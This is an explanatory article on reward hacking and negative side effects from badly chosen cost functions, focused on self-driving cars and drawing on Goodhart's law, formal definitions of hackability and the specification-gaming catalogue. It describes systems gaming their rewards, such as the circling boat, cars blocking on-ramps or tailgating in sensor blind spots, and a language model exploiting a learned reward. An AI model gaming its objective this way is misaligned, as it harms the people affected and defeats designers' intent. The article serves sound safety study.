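# Reward Hacking and Negative Side Effects from Badly Chosen Cost Functions in Safety-Critical Machine Learning

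## What does a cost function do, and when is it the wrong one?

A cost function is a formula that scores the behaviour of a machine learning system, with lower scores meaning better behaviour. Training adjusts the system, usually a neural network with millions or billions of internal values, to make the score as low as the training procedure can. Engineers choose the cost function, supply data or a simulator, and test the resulting behaviour, rather than specifying how the system should act in every situation.

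The true objective is what the designers and the people affected want. For a self-driving car, it might be "drive well", which nobody knows how to compute. The cost function therefore uses a proxy, a quantity that a computer can measure, such as the minutes to arrival, the gap to the car ahead or the similarity to a recorded human drive. A system may score well on the proxy in a way that serves the true objective badly, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also damage something that the cost function leaves out, which they call a negative side effect.

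### How training uses the formula

In supervised learning, the system learns from examples that people have already labelled, such as camera images with a box around each pedestrian. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* lists the detection of traffic signs, pedestrians and road markings among the uses in cars. The cost function here usually goes by the name of loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give the standard notation: x is an input, y is its correct label, h is the function that the system learns, and L(h(x), y) is the loss on one example, for instance the squared error (h(x) − y)². Training looks for the h with the smallest average loss over the m examples at hand:

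$$\text{average loss of } h = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

The hope is that the average will also be small over the cases that the system meets later.

Imitation learning applies the same method to behaviour. In driving, the input is a traffic situation, the label is what a human driver did next, and the loss typically grows with the distance between the system's path and the human's. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on data from human drivers.

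A loss of this kind depends only on the prediction and the label. A planned path one metre from the human's path gets the same loss whether that metre is empty asphalt or has a cyclist in it. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the usual losses are abstract measures of error, and that a loss expressing human cost may also have to depend on the situation x.

In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") acts, receives a number as its reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Waymo now trains its driving software this way in simulation.

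The mathematics is short. A policy π is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. Following the policy produces a trajectory τ, a full sequence of situations s and actions a, such as a single drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define the return of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards:

$$G(\tau) = R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \dots + R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, s_T)$$

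R is the reward function, which looks at one situation, the action taken there and the situation that follows. Since other road users vary from drive to drive, the same policy earns different returns on different days. Its performance is the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$$

Nobody can observe J directly, but the average return over many drives estimates it.

An invented example shows the effect of taking an expectation. Suppose a reward function gives 50 points for arriving and deducts 1 point for each minute and 200 points for a collision. A cautious policy that always arrives in 12 minutes without a collision has J = 50 − 12 = 38. A hurried policy arrives in 8 minutes but hits another car on one trip in a hundred, so its J is 50 − 8 − 2 = 40. Training that maximises J will prefer the hurried policy. Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimiser is only as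 good as the metric it optimises. Here, the algorithm correctly found the best policy under a reward function whose designer had made a collision equivalent to 200 minutes of driving.

Other fields use different terms for these quantities. Motion planners and control engineers use cost, which is the return or reward multiplied by −1, utility theorists use utility, and people who work with evolutionary algorithms use fitness. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of an open textbook, notes that a loss function is often called an objective function, and that flipping its sign turns minimisation into maximisation. The terms are not exact synonyms. Fitness, for example, may mean the average over a fixed number of trials, whereas J is a true expectation. But a flaw in a reward function remains when the sign is flipped to make it a cost function, so findings about one also apply to the other.

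The choice of training method matters more. Imitation learning penalises a model whenever it departs from what people did, which keeps it near human behaviour even if the loss is crude. Reinforcement learning alone has no such penalty, and Dharna and colleagues describe models trained with it as exceptionally prone to exploiting the objective. Many recent driving planners are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on a benchmark score. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examine this practice in *When the Score Becomes the Target*.

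### Safety-critical uses, and why driving is the main case

Many flawed cost functions cause only minor problems. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm only when its human cost exceeds some threshold of severity. They define safety as reducing both the risk of harms and epistemic uncertainty about them. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing them. On this basis, they distinguish self-driving cars and surgical robots from web advertising, media recommendation and spam filters, whose errors rarely cause severe and immediate harm.

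Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a system that only makes recommendations to people can do limited harm, whereas one that controls a physical process can do damage that people may be unable to correct. A use is safety-critical if the system's errors can kill or seriously injure someone.

Driving is clearly safety-critical. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), and they are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. Learned driving systems are also in use outside the laboratory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. Researchers have also published reward functions and benchmark scores for driving in enough detail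 for others to check them.

Driving is also very hard to reduce to one number. Knox and colleagues list what a complete formula would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and the climate. Someone must measure each of these and decide how to weigh them against each other. People will disagree about the weights because passengers, taxi companies, regulators and residents have different interests, and driving culture differs between regions. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a given formula serves all these people.

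Much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at the end, when the car has or has not arrived, so a learner has trouble working out which of thousands of earlier actions deserve credit. Designers are tempted to add rewards along the way for behaviour that they think leads to the goal (reward shaping), but each added reward could encourage the wrong behaviour.

For machines that act in the physical world, Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to avoid these problems by listing every possible outcome and assigning each one a cost, because there are too many outcomes to list, let alone ask people about. A driving system will therefore normally have some gap between its proxy and the true objective. The size of that gap matters, as does whether and how the optimiser exploits it.

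### A wrong objective, and other ways to fail

Harmful behaviour can have causes other than a badly chosen cost function. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, and illustrate each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A cleaning robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because the direct route is faster, which is a negative side effect. If it is rewarded for finding no mess, it may disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque, which is reward hacking.

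A different problem arises when the designer has a sound way to judge behaviour but cannot use it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside a stray mobile phone. Asking the office staff whether they have lost anything would settle doubtful cases, but nobody can ask them about every object in every training run. Training then has to rely on something quicker, such as a check for visible dirt. This problem differs from having a wrong objective, but the difference is small in practice because the quick check is itself a proxy. Amodei and colleagues note that a thorough evaluation might penalise a side effect or detect a hack that the quick check misses.

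Finally, learning may go wrong even when the objective is right. There may be too little data, the data may be badly chosen, or the model may be too weak to represent good behaviour. A robot that is still experimenting may push a wet mop into an electrical socket. A change of environment can also cause failures, since behaviour learned in an office can be dangerous on a factory floor. According to Varshney and Alemzadeh, the training examples in supervised learning may come from different conditions than those the system later meets, or may include almost none from large regions of possible situations, so that the system's answers there rest on built-in assumptions instead of evidence.

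These cases differ in what fixes them. A pedestrian detector that fails in snow needs images of snow, and a planner that has not finished learning needs more training. Neither remedy helps a car whose reward function penalises collisions too lightly, because better learning brings the car closer to the policy that maximises its reward, which is the wrong policy.

Some failures can be blamed on either the cost function or a change in the environment. For example, a car penalized for crossing lane markings might drive well until roadworks divert traffic across the old lines, and then stop dead or squeeze against the barrier. One engineer may blame the changed environment. Another may say that the objective was wrong from the start, because nobody cared about the markings for their own sake, and that the roadworks only exposed the error. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first suggests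 collecting more data from roadworks, while the second suggests changing the penalty.

### Three ways in which a proxy misrepresents the goal

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers settle for a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise than the true objective. For example, a recommender system might be meant to improve its users' well-being, but that is hard to measure, so engineers use clicks or viewing time instead. Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misspecification and give an example of each from road traffic.

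**Wrong weights.** Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and uses the acceleration of cars as a proxy for emissions. Its true cost could be written as C = T + λA, where T is commute time, A is acceleration and λ is the weight the city gives to acceleration relative to commute time. A proxy cost function with too small a λ includes both terms but gives emissions too little weight. Minimizing it will trade a large rise in emissions for a few seconds off the commute. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting. The invented reward function above has the same defect because its penalty for collisions is too small.

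A cost function can measure the right concept with the wrong quantity. Congestion, for example, can mean a high average commute time or a low average speed. If nine cars move at 30 metres per second and a tenth stands still, their average speed is 27. That is higher than if all ten moved at 25, but the person in the stationary car never gets home. Pan and colleagues call this kind of error an ontological misspecification, and a simulated car in their experiments learned to exploit the difference between average speed and average commute time.

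**Too narrow a scope.** If monitoring every road costs too much, a city may measure speeds only on its highways. A traffic controller can then improve the measured speeds by pushing congestion onto local streets. The highway measurements are accurate, but they don't include the harm to local traffic.

The boundaries between the three are loose. One of the proxies that Pan and colleagues built, for a simulated epidemic, omits the political cost of restrictions. They class this as ontological, but omitting a term is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so it could also be classed as a weighting error. The taxonomy works best as a list of things to check in a formula: the weights, the choice of quantities, and the places and times that the measurement covers.

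A misspecified proxy does not always do damage. Pan and colleagues built nine of them across simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, and found that the true reward dropped in five: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine hand-built cases cannot establish which kind is the most dangerous, but they suggest that a designer can sometimes get a weight wrong and still get acceptable behaviour.

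### Two hazards for a self-driving car

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) applied the ideas of Amodei and colleagues to cars in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They looked for hazards that machine learning might add to those already covered by ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Two of the hazards they name come from faults in the reward function.

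A badly chosen reward function can lead a self-driving car to break traffic laws to arrive sooner. If the function rewards early arrival and has no term for red lights, running a red light raises the return whenever it causes no crash. Adding a penalty helps only if it outweighs the reward for the time saved.

The other example is a car that exploits weaknesses in its sensors to escape the penalty for driving too close to other vehicles. The designer cares about the actual gap, d, but the car has only its measured gap, d̂. The reward function might therefore subtract 10 points whenever d̂ falls below two metres. Most of the time d̂ is close to d and the penalty works. Suppose, however, that the sensors fail to detect a neighbouring vehicle at one particular angle. Some training trajectories will put the car at that angle by chance. These trajectories avoid the penalty and keep the rest of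 their reward, so their return is higher, and training makes the actions that led there more likely. After enough repetitions, and without any intention to deceive, the car drives too close where it cannot measure the distance.

The cleaning robot that shuts its eyes is another example of this problem. Amodei and colleagues trace it to goals that an agent can only partly observe. The task is to bring the world into some state, but the reward depends on what the agent perceives of that state. A designer who trains in simulation can close this loophole, because the simulator holds every vehicle's true position and can compute the penalty from d itself. Data from real roads does not provide those positions with the same certainty.

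Salay and colleagues present both hazards as possibilities, without evidence from an experiment or recorded incident. They argue that the existing guidelines of ISO 26262 can accommodate both hazards, since each results from a fault that engineers could in principle find. That depends on somebody recognising the reward function as the faulty part. The standard defines a hazard in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, but a car that tailgates so closely that the vehicle ahead falls in its sensors' blind spot may pass every check that compares its behaviour with its reward.

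## How does optimising a proxy turn into reward hacking?

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in behaviour they have already seen. Training then searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen, where the correlation may not hold. Behaviours that the proxy overrates have an advantage in this search over those it rates correctly, so training tends to select them even if they are rare.

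### Two boat races

Suppose a racing game gives 10 points for hitting a checkpoint and 100 for finishing, which ends the episode. One of the checkpoints reappears every 20 seconds. Human players head for the finish and reach it in about a minute, hitting three checkpoints on the way and scoring 130 points. Players who get lost or crash hit fewer checkpoints and may never finish. Anyone who compared these players' scores would conclude that points measure racing well.

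A learner starts by steering almost at random. On some attempts it drifts back over the checkpoint after the checkpoint has reappeared, and gets another 10 points. Those attempts have a higher return than similar ones without the extra hit, so training makes the turn back more likely, and later the turn after that. In a ten-minute episode, a boat that keeps circling hits the checkpoint 30 times and earns 300 points, compared with 130 for the boat that finishes.

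Whether circling outscores finishing also depends on the length of the episode. Circling earns half a point per second, so it overtakes the 130-point finish only after 260 seconds. In a four-minute episode, a boat that only circled would score less than one that finished. Raising the bonus for finishing doesn't remove the incentive to circle, because a boat can do both. It could circle for nine minutes, collect 270 points, and then race to the finish for another 130, for a total of 400. This plan beats an immediate finish however large the bonus is. Awarding points for each checkpoint only once would remove the reason to circle.

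OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle continuously, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

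Accounts of the case differ on where the points came from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a shaping reward that the designers added. According to OpenAI's first-hand account, they were the game's own score. If so, the researchers' mistake was to adopt an existing score without checking what else could raise it.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he remarked about monetary policy that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that go by this name.

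The simplest form is regressional. Let V be the true value of an option and M its measured value, with M = V + ε, where ε is random error. Picking the option with the highest M favours high true value, but it also favours large positive errors. If V and ε are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread, an option that measures 4 has an expected true value of only 2. A team that simulates a thousand versions of a driving planner and keeps the top scorer should therefore expect it to do worse on the road than its score suggests. In this simple model, the top scorer still has the highest expected true value, so the team would overestimate its performance but could not have used the scores to make a better choice. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

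In the extremal variant, selecting for high proxy values leads to cases where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal fails. The relationship may have been only an approximation, like a straight line that fits the observed range but not values outside it. Conditions may also be different in the extreme cases. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way. The circling boats are an example of this variant, because points tracked progress only among players who were trying to finish.

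The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Suppose that safe drivers seldom brake hard because they look well ahead. An engineer noticing this correlation might penalise hard braking. The penalty changes how the car brakes without improving how far ahead it looks, so training may produce a car that brakes gently even when a pedestrian is ahead. Manheim and Garrabrant give the simpler example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades without improving their learning.

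Adversarial cases involve another party with its own goals. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Whether a trained policy counts as another party is debatable. The boat had no goals before training, but like the cobra breeders, it raised the measure in a way that the people who set the reward had overlooked.

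The four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for safety work because an overestimate that leaves the ranking of options intact is much less dangerous than a search that finds a way to score highly without doing the intended task.

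El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large errors are. If such errors are rare but not vanishingly so, the highest scores come mostly from them, and optimising harder can make things worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and adds a benign form. It is awkward for safety to depend on very large errors in automated driving, because those are the errors a development team has the least data about.

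### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They take two reward functions and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

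where J is the expected return. In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such switch, the pair is unhackable, and a rise in the proxy can never come with a fall in the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. A designer can therefore sometimes leave terms out of a reward function safely, depending on what the omitted terms add up to.

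The safe case depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If the robot can act at random, the proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable, because a less valuable policy can score higher than a more valuable one. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of all days, has an expected proxy score of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1.

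Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training, or if both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract omits the second case, which makes its claim stronger than the theorem.

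The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here F^π(s, a) is how often, on average, the policy π takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less if the designer discounts future reward. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. The points of all stochastic policies fill a solid region, and each reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, even slightly, some small step from inside the region raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because they also fill a solid region.

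A finite set of policies may contain no change of policy that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues showed that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This rules out the case of two policies, where a proxy can only rank them in the same order as the true reward, in the opposite order, or equally. None of these rankings is all three of unhackable, informative and different from the true ranking. The paper reaches a similar impossibility result for planners that exploit errors in a learned model of the world, but it has no matching positive result for finite sets.

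A reward function can be hackable in the impossibility theorem's sense without being dangerous. A driving reward function that overstates the price of fuel by one cent will normally be hackable, because it will rank some pair of possible policies in the wrong order. The definition ignores how much true reward is lost and whether training would ever reach the worse policy. It also treats the two reward functions symmetrically, although Skalse and colleagues point out that a behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value is usually no worry, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

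The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on the proxy alone. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the set of possible policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward function.

### Hacking as a fall below ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition of reward hacking that matches how people use the term. In their example, training on the true reward with its sign reversed will certainly lower the true reward, but calling this reward hacking would be odd because the reversed function was never a sensible proxy. They also ask how bad the result has to be, since mediocre behaviour does not obviously count as a hack.

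Their answer to both problems is a base policy, meaning the behaviour that the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a),\, R_{\text{true}}(s,a)\big) = r > 0$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for that proxy, does worse on the true reward than the base policy:

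$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

One example is a traffic simulation, used earlier by Pan and colleagues, in which a few automated cars can influence a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under a standard model of human driving, as a designer would expect. After training on average speed, the automated cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. True reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380 after training, roughly 25 times worse.

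Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of epidemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small gridworld, and in a language model trained on a learned reward. Most of these were already established examples of hacking, so they show that the definition covers familiar cases but are weaker evidence of how well it handles doubtful ones.

Comparing a driverless car with ordinary human driving is attractive because people already ask whether such cars are safer than human drivers. But the result depends heavily on the base policy, and a dangerous car may pass if the base is a reckless driver. The comparison also uses an average, so if the true reward is written as a single sum, saving a little time on every trip could offset a rare and terrible failure. The required correlation may also be tiny, since any r above zero is enough.

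A policy can also get worse during training without falling below the threshold. Suppose that human drivers score 70 on the true objective, a half-trained planner scores 90, and further training on the proxy lowers the planner's score to 75. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, no hacking has occurred, even though the planner has lost 15 points. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a working test that would catch this decline by identifying steps in training where the proxy rises and independently assessed performance falls. The paper acknowledges that this test can miss exploits that are present from the beginning or that raise the proxy without changing real performance.

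Other recent work also uses the base-policy definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it because it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of correlated proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves derived a training method that penalises departures from the base policy.

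*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines how different kinds of error in a proxy affect learning. A high proxy reward for a bad output can cause hacking. A middling reward for a bad output can stall training near that output for a long time, if the reward is above what the policy earns on average but below what the best output would earn. The final optimum is still correct, but the learner is slow to reach it. Other errors are harmless or even speed up learning, so the number of errors in a reward function is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

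### The catalogue of specification gaming

The boat race is one of many such cases. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By 2020 they had collected about 60 examples. The term is broader than reward hacking because it covers evolutionary algorithms, program-repair tools and game-playing software as well as reinforcement learning. A copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, gives a short description and an origin for each case.

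Reward hacking often involves loops. A simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it.

Many other entries involve errors in a simulator. In a case from 1998, an evolved program for landing aircraft created forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and treated them as zero, which gave a perfect landing score. Although this bug would not occur in a real landing, Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment, and that real tasks involve such assumptions too. For example, a system that optimises road traffic might depend on the assumption that the routing infrastructure has no software faults.

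In another group of cases, the system's behaviour produces a misleading measurement. One hobbyist trained a robot vacuum cleaner to go fast without hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. A robot hand meant to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, and the human judge believed it had succeeded. A program-repair tool, scored on how well its output matched a reference file, deleted the file and produced no output.

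The hazards that Salay and colleagues described for cars are of the same kind. A car that tailgates where its sensors cannot detect the other vehicle resembles the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards, but the consequences are far worse. The cars that block on-ramps exploit a badly chosen quantity, much like a robot arm in the catalogue. The arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it turned the red block over instead because its reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face.

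Some entries are a matter of judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on a spectrum with a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its game. Both were unexpected ways to achieve a stated objective, but people welcomed AlphaGo's move. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell welcome solutions from unwelcome ones.

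A catalogue like this proves that the failure is possible in many kinds of system, and it helps engineers think of loopholes they would otherwise miss. It cannot show how often the failure happens, because nobody submits the training runs in which the proxy worked. Contributors send in striking and funny cases, so dull failures that reduce performance by a few per cent are probably missing. Most of the entries come from games and simulations, so they are little guide to the severity of harm in traffic. The entries also vary in quality. The source for the vacuum cleaner story is a tweet, and a note in one video game entry says that the supposed bug may be an intended feature. For the five failures found by Pan and colleagues, we do know the total number of proxies, which was nine, but nine hand-built cases cannot give a rate for real systems either.

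Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes. They suspect that the designers had already found such loopholes by trial and error and adjusted the reward function until the behaviour went away. The remaining problems were milder. In one racing simulation, the cars did not take the best line through the track because the reward function favoured staying in the centre.

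### Who did the hacking?

Knox and colleagues object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which they say "unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed function. They have a good case, since the boat in the lagoon did what its reward function rewarded, and did it better than people could. Krakovna and colleagues also attribute the problem to the specification of the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a researcher who only wants to test a learning algorithm can regard the exploit as a success.

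Describing a car as having cheated can mislead a safety investigation. Engineers may look for a fault in the learned policy and retrain it with the same reward function, which will reward the same behaviour again. The learning algorithm also matters, since a weaker one might never have found the exploit, but the error was already in the reward function.

Knox and colleagues suggest a check on the reward function. An engineer takes a drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and estimates the return of both versions. If the unwanted version earns more, the reward function probably has a loophole. In the invented boat race, the unwanted version earns 300 points and the other earns 130, and further training would not change that. The check works only if somebody has already noticed the behaviour. Knox and colleagues warn that a subtle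 loophole may reduce performance only a little, which makes it hard to find by watching what the system has learned.

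## Why does a system cause side effects that its cost function never mentions?

A system can do the job its designers intended and still cause damage along the way, because its cost function doesn't penalise that damage. This doesn't require a loophole like the one that let the boat collect unintended points by circling in its lagoon. Amodei and colleagues explain such side effects as implicit indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives everything else a weight of zero, so an optimiser will cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task.

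### The price of a puddle

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules but splashes people on the pavement because it doesn't slow down for puddles. Driving through puddles without slowing down is optimal if the cost function counts only travel time.

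Suppose a trip takes 600 seconds if the car keeps its speed through the puddle and 602 if it slows. With the cost C = T, where T is travel time, the fast drive is cheaper by two seconds and the car keeps its speed. The number of people standing beside the puddle does not enter the calculation. The car would soak a whole bus queue to save two seconds, or a tenth of a second. Now add a splash term:

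$$C = T + wS$$

S is the number of people the car soaks, and w is the penalty for soaking one person, in seconds of travel time. With one person beside the puddle, the fast drive has a cost of 600 + w and the slow drive has a cost of 602, so the car slows down if w is above 2. With four people, it slows down if w is above 0.5. A designer who sets w to ten seconds and one who sets it to ten minutes would therefore get the same behaviour here.

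A sensible weight works only if the car can detect where people are. Suppose that w = 5, that one puddle in ten has a person beside it, and that the car's scene description includes puddles but not people on the pavement. The expected penalty for driving fast is then half a second per puddle, less than the two seconds lost by slowing, so the car speeds through all of them. A weight above 20 would make it slow at every puddle, losing an average of 20 seconds for each person kept dry.

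Indifference also pushes behaviour to extremes. Let the time to cross a wet stretch of length d at speed v be d/v, and let the splash grow with the square of the speed, as kv². The car then minimises d/v + wkv², which gives a best speed of

$$v = \left(\frac{d}{2wk}\right)^{1/3}$$

Dividing w by eight doubles the best speed. As w approaches zero, the best speed grows without limit, so a car whose cost function has no splash term will go as fast as the law or its engine allows.

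Leaving something out of the cost function sometimes does no damage, because the fastest way to do the task happens not to affect it. But Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and a disruption is more likely to do harm than good. A planner trained by imitation may avoid some side effects without an extra cost term if the recorded drivers avoided them, for example by slowing for puddles.

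A side effect can also occur under a reasonable objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Avoiding obstacles was the right objective, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. The right repair was to add that information, as engineers later did, rather than to change the cost function.

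### Who pays, and why a list falls short

Adding a term for every harm would require a complete list of outcomes, which Varshney and Alemzadeh thought nearly impossible to write. Amodei and colleagues also see too many possible harms to list: a robot carrying a box across a room could break a vase, but it could also short an electrical socket or damage the walls. Some harms appear only after a product reaches new users. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a hazard that emerged only once a robot vacuum cleaner was in use in Asia, when it pulled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea. They give three reasons why a system may lack information about its side effects: designers find them hard to foresee, conditions in use differ from those in testing, and people differ in which side effects they mind.

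An automated car can harm several groups of people. Its passengers feel the potholes and the hard braking. The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2018 that a car can frighten its own driver by swerving repeatedly to find its lane. Other drivers have to react when the car brakes without warning, and pedestrians get splashed. If the car stops in the only clear lane, it delays an ambulance crew, but a cost function that measures only the car's own trip does not count that delay.

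Most people affected by these side effects are not customers. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding such externalities. On this view, nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect more broadly, as any real-world change that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. That includes welcome and harmless changes, which is a problem for any method that penalises change in general.

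Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, whether they occur every time or only sometimes, whether the system can observe them, and whether they stop it from finishing its task. They suspect that many are moderately severe, harmful but not bad enough to withdraw the product, such as when a car drives through a puddle and splashes pedestrians. They class a car's failure to notice a construction worker's hand signals as safety-critical instead.

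### Penalising change itself

Since nobody can list every vase, several researchers have tried to penalise disruption in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state has departed from that baseline, and β weights the penalty. A ban on all irreversible change would be too strict, because an agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs. A penalty lets the agent break eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough, but still discourages it from breaking a vase for the small gain of a shortcut.

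The departure d needs a definition that works without a list of valuable objects. One candidate asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Its flaw is that any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no further charge. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages over all possible states s:

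$$d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t;\, s) - R(s_t;\, s),\; 0\big)$$

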